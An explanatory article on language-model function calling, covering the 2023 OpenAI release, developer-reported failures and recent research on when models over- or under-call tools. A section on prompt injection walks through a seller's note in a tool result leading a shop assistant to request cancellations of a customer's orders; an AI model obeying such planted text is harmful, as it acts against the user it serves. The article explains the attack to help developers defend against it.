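# How reliable language-model function calling is, and why the caller decides what runs

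## How a function call works, and what OpenAI released in June 2023

Function calling, which many developers call tool use, lets a language model answer with a structured request to run a function, as well as with text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, so a model on its own can explain how to cancel an order but cannot cancel it. Function calling gives the model a fixed format for specifying the function and its input values, so that an ordinary program can read the request and act on it. Assistants that search the web, agents that edit code and shop chatbots that issue refunds all work this way.

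A tool is a function that a developer has described to the model by name, purpose and arguments (the values it takes as input). A tool call is the model's request to run a tool. The caller is the application that queries the model, receives the tool call and decides whether to run it. A tool call has no effect until a program runs it. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, writes in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The reliability of a product that depends on function calling therefore depends on both the calls the model writes and the checks the caller makes before running them.

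### One call from start to finish

Take an online shop with a support chat. The shop's developers want the model to be able to request cancellations, so every query their program sends to the model includes a declaration of one tool:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "cancel_order",
  "description": "Cancel an order that has not shipped. Use only when the customer asks to cancel.",
  "parameters": {
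    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1042"
      },
      "refund": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["full", "store_credit"],
        "description": "Money back, or credit with the shop"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "refund"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

JSON is a plain-text format for data, with names and values inside braces. The part under `parameters` is the schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments in a notation called JSON Schema. It requires both arguments, allows two values for `refund` and rules out any extra argument. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, OpenAI's servers insert the whole declaration into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in a syntax the model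 saw in training, and OpenAI bills it as input like any other text.

Now a customer writes that she wants to cancel order A-1042 and would like her money back, not a voucher. The model returns this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7f3a",
  "name": "cancel_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A-1042\", \"refund\": \"full\"}"
}
```

That is OpenAI's format. Anthropic uses other field names and delivers the arguments as a JSON object, where OpenAI delivers a string. Nothing has happened to the order yet. The `arguments` field holds text that the model generated, and the caller has to turn it into data before checking anything. A fairly careful caller might do so like this, in Python, where `customer` comes from the shop's own login system:

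```python
handlers = {"cancel_order": cancel_order}

def handle(call, customer):
    if call.name not in handlers:
        return "error: no such tool"
    try:
        args = json.loads(call.arguments)
        jsonschema.validate(args, schemas[call.name])
    except (json.JSONDecodeError, jsonschema.ValidationError) as e:
        return f"error: {e}"
    order = orders.get(args["order_id"])
    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer.id:
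        return "error: this customer has no such order"
    if order.shipped:
        return "error: order has already shipped"
    return handlers[call.name](**args)
```

If every check passes, the last line cancels the order. The caller then sends the outcome back with the same `call_id`, which ties the result to the request:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_7f3a",
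  "output": "{\"status\": \"cancelled\", \"refund\": \"full\", \"amount\": \"48.00 EUR\"}"
}
```

The caller sends this in a second query, along with the tool declaration, the customer's message and the model's own call. The model can then tell the customer that 48 euros are on the way. The caller returns the error strings in the Python the same way, so a model given "order has already shipped" can explain the problem to the customer or write a better call. One response can contain several calls or none. Anthropic describes the procedure as a `while` loop, in which the caller keeps running tools and continuing the conversation as long as the model keeps stopping to request them.

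### Six questions about a call

Whether a call like this one should run comes down to six questions, and the cancellation example can fail any of them.

1. Was a call needed? The customer only asks whether she can still cancel A-1042, and the model returns the call that cancels it. Calling a tool that is not needed is over-calling. Under-calling is the opposite failure: she does ask to cancel, the model replies in friendly prose that it has done so, and it writes no call. The order ships anyway.
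2. Does it parse? The arguments arrive as `{"order_id": "A-1042", "refund": "full"` with the closing brace missing, and `json.loads` raises an error.
3. Does the tool exist? The model returns a call to `refund_order`, which the shop never declared.
4. Is it schema-valid? `{"order_id": "A-1042", "refund": "cash"}` parses without trouble, but "cash" is not one of the two allowed values.
5. Are the values right? `{"order_id": "A-1024", "refund": "full"}` fits the schema and names a different order. So does a call with `"store_credit"`, which the customer had just ruled out.
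6. Is the action permitted? The customer types the number of somebody else's order and the model copies it correctly. The call is exactly what she asked for, and she has no right to it.

The Python function above checks whether the call parses, whether the tool exists and whether the arguments fit the schema. It also checks permission, as far as the shop has written its rules into code. It cannot tell whether a call was unnecessary, and it catches a wrong value only if that value happens to fail one of these checks. If the customer meant a different order but A-1024 is also theirs, the call passes every check. Catching that mistake requires knowing which order the customer meant, and only the customer is certain to know. Strict mode, a setting in which a provider guarantees schema-valid arguments under stated conditions, does not catch it either, because A-1024 is a valid string.

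Developers can prevent some of the failures by designing functions carefully. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the customer opened the chat from the page of a particular order, the shop can declare a tool without `order_id` and have its own code supply the number, so the model can't swap digits. The list of allowed values for `refund` also helps prevent errors. OpenAI's guide gives `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)` as an example of bad design, because its arguments allow a request to switch the light on and off at once.

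### Tools by prompt alone

Language models could request tool calls before any company sold the feature. *Function Calling is All You Need* (Bigio, 2025), a workshop by an OpenAI engineer, traces the practice back to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to use a fixed set of browser commands. The application parsed each command, ran it and added the result to the model's input. Meta's Toolformer learned to insert calls to a calculator, a translator and a few other services into running text. In training, an inserted call counted as useful if its answer made the rest of the sentence easier to predict. Both projects trained a model to use particular tools, so neither helped a shop that wanted an off-the-shelf model to call its own `cancel_order` function.

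Such a shop had to rely on the prompt. The best-known method was ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The developer described the tools in plain English and instructed the model to write a thought, then a line such as `Action: cancel_order[A-1042, full]`, and stop. The program searched the text for that line with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), ran the function, added the result on a line beginning `Observation:`, and let the model continue. A stray bracket or an extra sentence could prevent a match. A later variant asked for JSON instead of the action line. According to *JSON and OpenAI Function-Calling Agents*, a lesson in an Educative online course, this variant handles tools with several arguments much better but still depends on the model following instructions, which isn't guaranteed.

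Developers found this tiresome. On the day of OpenAI's release, about 1,400 of them listened to an online discussion, which Latent Space published as *Emergency Pod* (2023). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, said there that he had tried to build the pattern and found it hard to get a model to request the right function in the right way at the right time. The host introduced another speaker, Riley Goodside of the company Scale, as the man who had got Google's chatbot Bard to produce clean JSON by telling it that people would die otherwise.

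### The June 2023 release

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that it had fine-tuned two models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, to detect when a user's message needed a function and to respond with JSON that fits the function's declaration. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the wanted behaviour. Developers now passed their declarations in a parameter of the API, the interface through which programs query the model, and got the call back in its own field, so they no longer had to search for it in prose. OpenAI's examples included `get_current_weather`, `send_email` and `sql_query(query: string)`. In the last of these, the model writes an entire database query, which can be wrong and still run without an error.

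Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, a note on his blog the same day, described the feature as in effect the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to carry it out. He was excited about it, and in the Latent Space discussion he argued that developers who kept asking for reliable JSON had mostly wanted it to build function calling, which OpenAI had now given them directly. The podcast's host, who goes by swyx, was less enthusiastic. He said developers had long been prompting models to produce JSON and choose from lists, and that OpenAI had built this practice into the product without making it reliable enough for code to depend on.

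Goodside's technical explanation was that a model writes its output one token (a short chunk of text) at a time, choosing each from a large vocabulary. Fine-tuning makes a misplaced brace or an invented argument less likely, but the model can still choose those tokens at any step. People were already trying an alternative on open models, which was to block any token that would break a given grammar, making malformed output impossible. OpenAI had not done that in June 2023, so there were, in Goodside's words, "no guarantees there".

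OpenAI's announcement described JSON that "adheres to the function signature", but a comment in the source code of its JavaScript library warned that the model does not always generate valid JSON and may make up parameters that the schema does not contain. The forum post *Don't trust the output for functions* reproduced the comment, which ended, "Validate the arguments in your code before calling your function." The library also marked the function's name as optional, which the post took to mean that a program should not count on getting even a name.

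### What developers reported that week

*New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (Virtualization Review, 20 June 2023), a trade-press article, reported that five of the ten most popular posts on OpenAI's developer forum mentioned function calling. The post with the most replies, *Function Calling very unreliable*, came from a developer who had moved a working chatbot from hand-parsed prompts to the new feature and found it worse. The model made more syntax errors in inputs than before, regularly passed the wrong parameters, and tended to repeat a mistake once it had made one. GPT-4 did no better, though it had been quite reliable with the old manual method. Another developer in the thread had given the model a clock function and a news search function, and it kept requesting the time and the news in turn without stopping. The first developer guessed that the model was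 just continuing the pattern of repeated calls already in the conversation.

Callers probably caused some of this themselves. A participant in the thread *Function Calling very unreliable*, apparently the author of the original complaint, later realised that the program might have left the model's responses out of the history it sent back, so the results arrived without the matching function calls. Further down the thread, a developer who had four functions working in a chain, apparently the one whose clock had looped, was becoming "impressed".

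Invented functions are harder to blame on the caller. In a forum thread headed *Function Calling*, a developer declared a single tool, a query function for the calculation service WolframAlpha, and asked for the 1337th prime number. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, almost always returned a call to a function named `python`, which the developer had not declared. The `arguments` field contained the source code of a short program for finding primes instead of JSON. The posted response is dated 14 June, a day after the release. The developer then replaced the WolframAlpha function with a JavaScript evaluator and asked the same question 100 times. The model called the JavaScript function once and `python` the other 99 times.

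Other developers confirmed the behaviour and tried various fixes. One declared a dummy `python` function with the description "Not implemented", which worked for a while before the model called `python` again. Several people told the model in the system prompt never to call `python`, but it still did. One developer added a false entry to the conversation saying that `python` had run and was unavailable, and the model then called WolframAlpha correctly, but the next poster could not reproduce this. Another handled the call in code instead of trying to prevent it. Whenever the model called `python`, the program sent a message saying that no such function existed and listing the ones that did, and the model then picked a real one. Two participants guessed at the cause without evidence. One suspected a leftover from OpenAI's tuning of its models for ChatGPT's code interpreter, and the other thought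 the models were hallucinating, meaning that they were producing plausible output with no basis.

Some developers also got invalid JSON. *OpenAI Function Calling*, a developer's notes on trying the feature, describes this happening with gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a version of the cheaper model that accepts longer input. Switching to gpt-4-0613 and removing one field description fixed the problem, but gpt-4-0613 was slower and cost more. In *This is how I handle the "python" Function Calling in chat API*, another thread from that year, developers compared ways of handling bad output. One validated every call against a schema and sent the errors back to the model to fix, and another repeated the whole request up to three times.

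This evidence shows little about how often calls went wrong. People post when something breaks, most of them gave one prompt and no count, and the most insistent advocate of validation in these threads was promoting AlphaWave, his own validation library. The 100-run test does have a count, but it covers only one question on the weaker of the two models. It does show that a model trained for function calling could ignore the list of functions it was given nearly every time on an ordinary question.

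The problems continued with OpenAI's next models, released in November 2023. In *New models are incapable of proper function calling*, a developer complained that "every single function is called (sometimes twice!)", then added in an update that GPT-4 Turbo gave much better results than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same requests. In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, users of Google's Gemini models have since described a problem similar to the `python` one, in which the model sometimes writes Python code instead of JSON, mostly when the arguments are long strings or lists of objects.

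### Why the caller runs the function

OpenAI left execution to the caller, though it could have asked developers to upload their functions to run on its own servers. In its current guide, it still tells developers that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result". OpenAI did not argue for this arrangement in the 2023 announcement, but the shop example makes the reasons fairly plain.

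Cancelling an order requires write access to the order database and an account with a payment company. The shop holds the credentials for both, and the model doesn't need them. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only the schema and the result, never the code that runs in between. A customer cannot get a model to reveal a password that has never been in its input. The shop also knows who has logged in, whereas the model has only the conversation, in which any customer can claim to be the manager.

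*Tool Use Concepts*, a developer guide for Claude, recommends that developers write the loop themselves when they need custom logging, conditions on which calls run, or a human's approval. A developer on OpenAI's forum had the same idea in the first week, and kept the declared functions in a lookup table so that the program could check each name before executing anything. If the wrong order is cancelled, the customer will complain to the shop, not to OpenAI. The shop has the best reason to check because it has to cover the loss.

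Bigio sums this up by saying that the application owns the boundary between a proposed operation and an actual change, but an application can own that boundary without checking the operations it runs. The example loop in the written version of his workshop looks up the function by name and runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied, in one line, without checking the schema or permissions. A caller that runs everything this way has still decided what to run. An invented function name would crash the program, and a well-formed request to cancel the wrong order would go through. This is teaching code and shouldn't be held to the standards of a real shop's software, but many people start from teaching code.

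### Prompt injection, and advice that bound nobody

Validation does not prevent prompt injection, a problem OpenAI mentioned on the day of the release. In prompt injection, the model obeys text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose the shop hosts outside sellers and also declares a tool `get_order`, which returns an order's details along with a free-text note from the seller. A seller who wants a rival's orders cancelled writes in the note that the assistant should cancel everything else this customer has bought. When the customer asks when her parcel will arrive, the model calls `get_order`, reads the note in the result, and may then return a series of `cancel_order` calls. These calls pass every check in the Python above because they parse, name a real tool, fit the schema, and apply to orders that belong to the logged-in customer.

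OpenAI did not use the term, but it linked to a working demonstration in which untrusted data from a tool's output led a model to take unintended actions. It described the risk as an open research question. In the meantime, it advised developers to take in information only from tools they trust and to ask the user to confirm before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. In the Latent Space discussion, Willison said this was the first time OpenAI had acknowledged the problem. He thought the advice was better than nothing, but worried that people would learn to click OK to everything.

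Developers did not have to include a confirmation step. OpenAI had been stricter with ChatGPT plugins, the earlier product that worked by the same mechanism. Latent Space noted that plugin users needed a paid subscription, could choose from about 400 approved plugins, and could turn on only three at a time. With the new API, any developer could connect any function, and OpenAI checked neither the function nor whether there was a confirmation step.

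In OpenAI's defence, developers had already been connecting models to email and databases by prompt alone, less reliably and without any advice, so the release did not create the danger, though it made the practice much easier. OpenAI also has no good way to enforce a confirmation step, because its servers send out a call and later receive a result, and it can't tell whether a person approved the call in between. This is not very comforting, since the control that lets developers refuse a call also lets careless ones run it without asking anyone.

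### Tools that the provider runs

There is by now an exception to the rule that the caller executes. Providers run some tools on their own servers. Bigio mentions OpenAI's code interpreter and file search. Anthropic does the same for web search, for fetching web pages, for running code in an isolated container, and for searching through large sets of tools. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the developer switches such a tool on in the request and writes no code to handle it. The model may search, read and search again several times within a single request. By the time the response reaches the application it normally contains both the calls and their results, so there is nothing left to approve. (When the model requests a web fetch and one of the caller's own tools at the same moment, Anthropic's servers hold back the fetch until the caller has returned its result.)

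When the provider runs a tool, the caller sets limits in advance. It can leave the tool off, cap the number of searches, or restrict them to a list of domains. That is arguably enough control for searching and reading, and Anthropic says that the vast majority of tool use still involves functions that developers define and run themselves. But provider-run tools bring in web pages written by strangers, which can carry prompt injection, and that text enters the same conversation in which the model can request `cancel_order`.

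The exception covers more than searching. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* includes among the server-side tools a connection to remote tool servers, which are separate programs that carry out calls. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking model applications to such servers. If the shop put `cancel_order` on one of these servers and connected it this way, the cancellation could go through without reaching the Python function in the shop's chat program, so the checks on ownership and shipping would have to run on the tool server.

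## Experiments on whether models call a tool only when they need it

The shop's checks on ownership and shipping don't show whether the customer wanted to cancel, so the shop relies on the model to call `cancel_order` at the right time. Researchers measure how well a model judges when to call a tool by giving it many tasks, working out which ones needed a call, and counting unnecessary calls (over-calls) and missed calls (under-calls).

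A single accuracy figure can hide which of the two errors a model makes. Suppose the shop tries two models on the same 1,000 customer messages, 200 of which need a tool call. These counts are invented:

| | Called | Did not call |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, call needed | 195 | 5 |
| Model A, call not needed | 95 | 705 |
| Model B, call needed | 105 | 95 |
| Model B, call not needed | 5 | 795 |

Both models made the right decision in 900 of 1,000 cases, a score of 90%. Model A made 95 unneeded calls and missed five needed ones. Model B made only five unneeded calls but missed 95 of the 200 needed ones, almost half. If the tool were `cancel_order`, model A would request cancellations for customers who never asked, and model B would fail to request them for customers who did. A model that never called the tool would still score 80%, because 800 of the cases needed no call.

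### What a particular model needs

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found almost this pair among real models. They first had to decide what counts as needing a tool. Whether a model needs a calculator for 867 × 671 depends on how well it multiplies, but most earlier studies had people or a strong model label each question once for all models.

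Cheng and colleagues asked each model every question ten times without a tool, with some randomness in its answers. They counted the tool as unnecessary for that model on a question only if all ten answers were right. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call.

They tested four small open models on 4,000 generated sums, from 21 + 59 up to chains of 39 numbers, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models' decisions failed to match their needs on 26.5 to 54.0% of the sums and 30.8 to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. The counts for the sums were:

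| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 54.0% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are about equally bad at calling a calculator only when they need it, but they make opposite errors. Qwen3-8B called it on 45% of the sums it could do reliably by itself, while Llama-3.1-8B didn't call it on 74% of the sums it couldn't do reliably by itself.

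These tendencies also change with the subject. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B instead called too rarely, skipping the search on 146 of the 215 questions where it needed help. Telling it to call tools less often might improve its decisions on arithmetic but worsen them on factual questions.

The exact rates depend on how strict the test of need is. An average of 26.2% of sums counted as needing the calculator when the researchers ran each question five times, and 34.7% when they ran it 15 times. Under the ten-run rule, a model that gets a sum right nine times out of ten counts as needing a calculator. That seems fair for a calculator, which is free and exact, but more doubtful for a search tool, which may well return the misconception that the question was built around. "Needed" here means that the model is unreliable without the tool, which doesn't imply that the tool would help.

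### When2Tool and the wording of the prompt

The obvious remedy for a model that calls too much is to tell it to call less. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested this with a benchmark named When2Tool. It has 18 environments, each a set of tools with tasks to match, and covers three reasons for needing a tool:

- The numbers may be too large. Adding 20 and 20 is easy, but multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is not.
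- The model may not have the fact. It can give the year of the Moon landing, but not the year of the "Accord of Velmorath", which the researchers made up.
- The procedure may be too long to follow without a slip, as when the model has to predict the output of a program that loops many times.

Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. To check these labels, the researchers had all six models attempt every task without tools. On average, the models solved 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. Fifteen of the environments have single-step tasks, which total 2,250 in the test set. Tasks in the other three have three steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the one before.

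The models were four sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models, all open and none at the frontier. With a neutral prompt, each made roughly 2,100 to 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, nearly two per task.

Some of these calls were necessary. One environment requires two calls per task, a search and then a request to read the document. "Easy" also means easy for the average model. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the easy tasks, but it could solve only 37% of the benchmark's easy tasks unaided, so it probably needed many of those calls. Llama-3.3-70B could solve about three quarters of them unaided, so its calls are harder to justify.

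Sun and colleagues then changed one instruction in the prompt. The table shows the average change across the six models, which made about 1.3 calls per task under the neutral prompt.

| Instruction about tools | Calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks (points) | Accuracy, hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| "expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
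| "do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 | −41.4 |

Qwen3-32B made nearly as many calls under the neutral prompt (2,404) as under a fourth instruction, which said tool use was mandatory (2,559).

Asking the models to be sparing with tool calls removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. They cut more calls where they needed them less, but the difference was much too small. For each call removed per task, accuracy fell by about 11 points on easy tasks and 31 on hard ones. Some of that gap is inevitable, because losing a call hurts accuracy more when the model needs it, but a model that could tell which tasks needed a tool would have cut almost no calls on the hard ones.

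The two Llama models became more accurate under the same instruction. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose by about a point as its calls fell from 4,377 to 3,431, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by two points. The finding that making fewer calls lowers accuracy therefore applies mostly to the Qwen models.

Even under the outright ban, the six models averaged more than half a call per task, and Qwen3-32B made 451 calls. Developers had a similar problem in 2023, when OpenAI's model called `python` even though they had told it never to. If the shop doesn't want the model to request a tool, it is safer to leave the tool out of the declaration.

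The wording "only if necessary" hardly changed how often most of the models called tools. Qwen3-32B went from 2,404 calls to 2,394, and Qwen3-14B from 2,211 to 2,175. Qwen3-4B made 266 fewer calls, but its accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

Sun and colleagues think that models contain information about which tasks need a tool but fail to use it when they generate text. They infer this from measurements inside the models and did not directly test why the phrase failed. A more mundane explanation fits just as well: a model trained to call tools may already treat a neutral prompt as if it said "when necessary", so adding the phrase changes nothing. The phrase also doesn't identify which tasks the model can't do without a tool. A warning about expense does add something new, a reason to call tools less often on every task.

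The researchers also tried having the model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. This helped somewhat on easy tasks, where the accuracy Qwen3-14B lost for each call saved fell from about 15 points to 7. But it badly hurt the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it was going to use a tool but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. That looks more like trouble with the format than bad judgement, but the caller receives no tool call either way. A developer who adds "first consider whether you need a tool" to a prompt should count the model's tool calls afterwards.

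### Reading the need from inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Sun and colleagues took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether that model would fail the task without tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

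After training on 900 tasks, the probe scored an AUROC of between 0.89 and 0.96 on the 2,250 others, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

A method called Probe&Prefill uses the probe's prediction to choose how the model's reply begins. If the probe predicts that the model can answer without a tool, the program starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with a sentence stating that a tool is needed. The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite. On average, this method cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while the best prompt with comparable accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%.

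Individual models varied widely around the average. Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly ten points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained five. With Qwen3-4B, the method's results also varied across existing sets of search questions. On one set it cut searches by 56% and slightly improved accuracy, but on another it cut them by only 6% and lowered accuracy by nearly three points.

Fine-tuning was less effective at reducing calls. The researchers trained three of the models on 900 examples of calling a tool when needed and answering directly otherwise. Accuracy rose by two or three points, but only the smallest model made noticeably fewer calls. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before.

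The probe reads the model's hidden states, so only the provider or a developer running an open model can use it. Developers who query a closed model over an API see only text and tool calls. The nearest substitute is to ask the model whether it can solve the task without tools and use the probability of a "No" as the signal. On Qwen3-4B, at about 0.76 tool calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe.

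The probe might be picking up how hard a task looks, for example from a twelve-digit number in the prompt, rather than showing that models "already know" when they need a tool, as Sun and colleagues put it. The researchers compared it with a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, the original probe gave 84.8% accuracy and the second 82.2%, but they accept that this does not rule out surface cues. When they applied the original probe to the search questions from outside the benchmark without retraining, its AUROC dropped to between 0.67 and 0.80. This suggests that the probe detects some general signal of need, but that much of its high score on the benchmark is specific to that benchmark.

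Cheng and colleagues used probes to find out whether the errors arise when the model judges if it needs the tool or when it acts on that judgment. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would make the call. For each question, they compared the actual need, the first probe's prediction and the model's action. In most mismatches, the first probe's prediction was right but the model's action contradicted it. This often happened even when the first probe was close to certain, so uncertainty over borderline questions does not explain it.

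The geometry of the probes fits this account. Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states, one from "not needed" to "needed" and the other from "no call" to "call". If the model based its calls on need, the two directions should line up. In the last layers at the last token, which produce the model's next word, they were close to perpendicular. The same was true in Llama-3.1-70B, where the cosine between the directions was −0.018 for sums and 0.026 for TruthfulQA (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

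They call this a knowing-doing gap. They have good evidence about the doing, since pushing the hidden state along the call direction reversed at least 94% of the wrong decisions on sums. The knowing is harder to establish, and they acknowledge that their evidence for it is only correlational. They trained the first probe on the correct labels and then treated its predictions as the model's own belief. A probe trained on the right answers will tend to be right, so most errors get attributed to the step from belief to action. The probe may also find information in the network that the model never uses.

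Engineers can use this information, even if it shouldn't be called knowledge. In a further test, the researchers forced the token that opens a tool call when the probe predicted that the model needed the tool, and blocked that token otherwise. On sums outside the training set, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, the method removed between a third and a half of the mismatches.

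Cheng and colleagues had each model answer yes or no to whether a tool was necessary before it started on the question. The answers only weakly matched whether the model actually needed one, and being asked changed what the model did next. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision on whether to call a tool on 49% of the sums. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every TruthfulQA question and then made no calls.

### When a call helps, and when it makes things worse

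A model can need help with a task and still get none from the tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure need and utility separately by running each task without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with the choice left to the model. Let s₀ be the score without the tool and s₁ the score with it, both between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if s₀ is below an acceptable level. The tool's utility is s₁ − s₀, which can be negative. For example, a search that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 has a utility of 0.3. If the model already scores 1 without the tool, the utility can't be positive.

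They then measure how the model itself perceives need and utility. For perceived need, they ask the model whether it needs help, without describing any tool. For perceived utility, they check whether it calls the tool when it has the choice. The second measure can overstate perceived utility, because it counts a model that calls the tool out of habit as expecting a benefit.

In the main test, seven models with access to web search each wrote a paragraph on each of 500 names taken from real chat logs. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them against the web. The score is the share of claims it found correct. The percentages in brackets are the share of names that the model searched for, or should have searched for.

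| Model | No search | Always search | Model's choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
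| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching would have raised its score by 13 points. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time, regardless of its answer when asked if it needed help. GPT-OSS-120B predicted well when it needed help and mostly acted accordingly, but it predicted poorly when a search would improve its answer.

GPT-5.5, the only closed model in the group, searched for 32% of the names, close to the ideal 39%, but did no better than with no search at all because it searched for the wrong ones. Its search rate alone would have suggested that it searched when it needed to. Wu and colleagues found that it misjudged when it needed help, which led to both wasted and missed searches, and that it sometimes searched after replying that it needed no help.

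The hindsight column overstates the ideal, though, because it takes the better of two scores for every name. Part of the apparent gain is luck that no real rule for calling the tool could reproduce. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran with more randomness than the other models because OpenAI doesn't allow a temperature of zero for it. The nine points between its score and the ideal are best read as an upper limit on what better calling decisions could gain.

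Some calls made the results worse. GPT-OSS-120B wrote accurate paragraphs on 150 of the names without searching, and when it had to search, its score dropped on 32% of them. Searching raised its score on 44% of the 350 names where it needed help.

Llama-3.2-3B did worse on word problems with large numbers when it could use a calculator freely. It called the calculator on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When it could use the calculator on only the first 20%, it got 14% right. The calculator didn't help because the model was bad at fitting the results into its answers.

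Wu and colleagues also gave the models a budget for calls. The models often exceeded it and made calls on tasks that gained little from them. A probe for need generally allocated the calls better than the models did. A probe for utility was less successful, probably because utility also depends on what the search will return, which the model's hidden state before the search can't contain.

### Asking for a detail, or admitting that no tool fits

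Besides calling a tool or answering directly, a model working as a shop assistant can ask for missing information or say that it can't do what was asked, and these are often the right choices. If a customer writes "please cancel my order" and has three open orders, the model should ask which one. If she wants to change her delivery address and the shop has declared only `cancel_order`, the model should tell her it can't do that.

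*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is a benchmark built around these two cases. Earlier tests of irrelevance detection checked only whether a model refrained from calling an unsuitable tool, not what it did instead. When2Call has 3,652 questions with four possible responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a request for more information, and an admission that the model can't help.

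The language model Mixtral 8x22B wrote the questions by altering existing ones. It removed a detail that the tool requires from some, and turned others into requests close to the tool's purpose but outside it, such as asking for a student's grades when the tool holds only student records. Ross and her co-authors estimate from a manual check that 92% of the questions are sound.

The models tested date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. GPT-4o responded in the right way 61% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 64%. Open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and xLAM families scored between 43 and 51%. Most of the open models often failed to say when they couldn't answer. The Llama models tended to call a tool anyway, while Qwen and xLAM more often answered directly or asked for information that would not have helped.

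When the researchers supplied no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67% of the time. GPT-4o did so 26% of the time, but that figure comes from a test subset with only 18 such questions.

Correcting one fault tended to cause the other. When Ross and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples of all the right responses, it became too cautious, and its score on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training on a right and a wrong response to the same question worked better. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way rose from 49% to 70% on When2Call, and its score on ordinary calls stayed level.

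Every question in When2Call is designed to require live information, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. When2Tool always provides the right tool and a complete request, so a model never has to ask for missing details or give up. A model could do well on either test and still handle the shop's customers badly.

### Is an unneeded call harmless?

For searches, the results of Wu and colleagues support the argument that over-calling hardly matters because an unnecessary lookup is better than a guess. None of the seven models scored better when it chose whether to search than when it searched every time, and GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral scored clearly worse when they chose. Searching was also cheap. The researchers put the cost of GPT-5.5's searches at $0.94, well under a cent each, compared with $5.80 for the whole task.

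These figures leave out some drawbacks of calling tools. Every call requires another query to the model, so the customer waits longer and the shop pays for more text. Sun and colleagues simulated all their tools on the local machine, so their call counts don't show how long a customer would wait. Every search is also another chance for prompt injection, and it can make a good answer worse, as the paragraphs by GPT-OSS-120B show.

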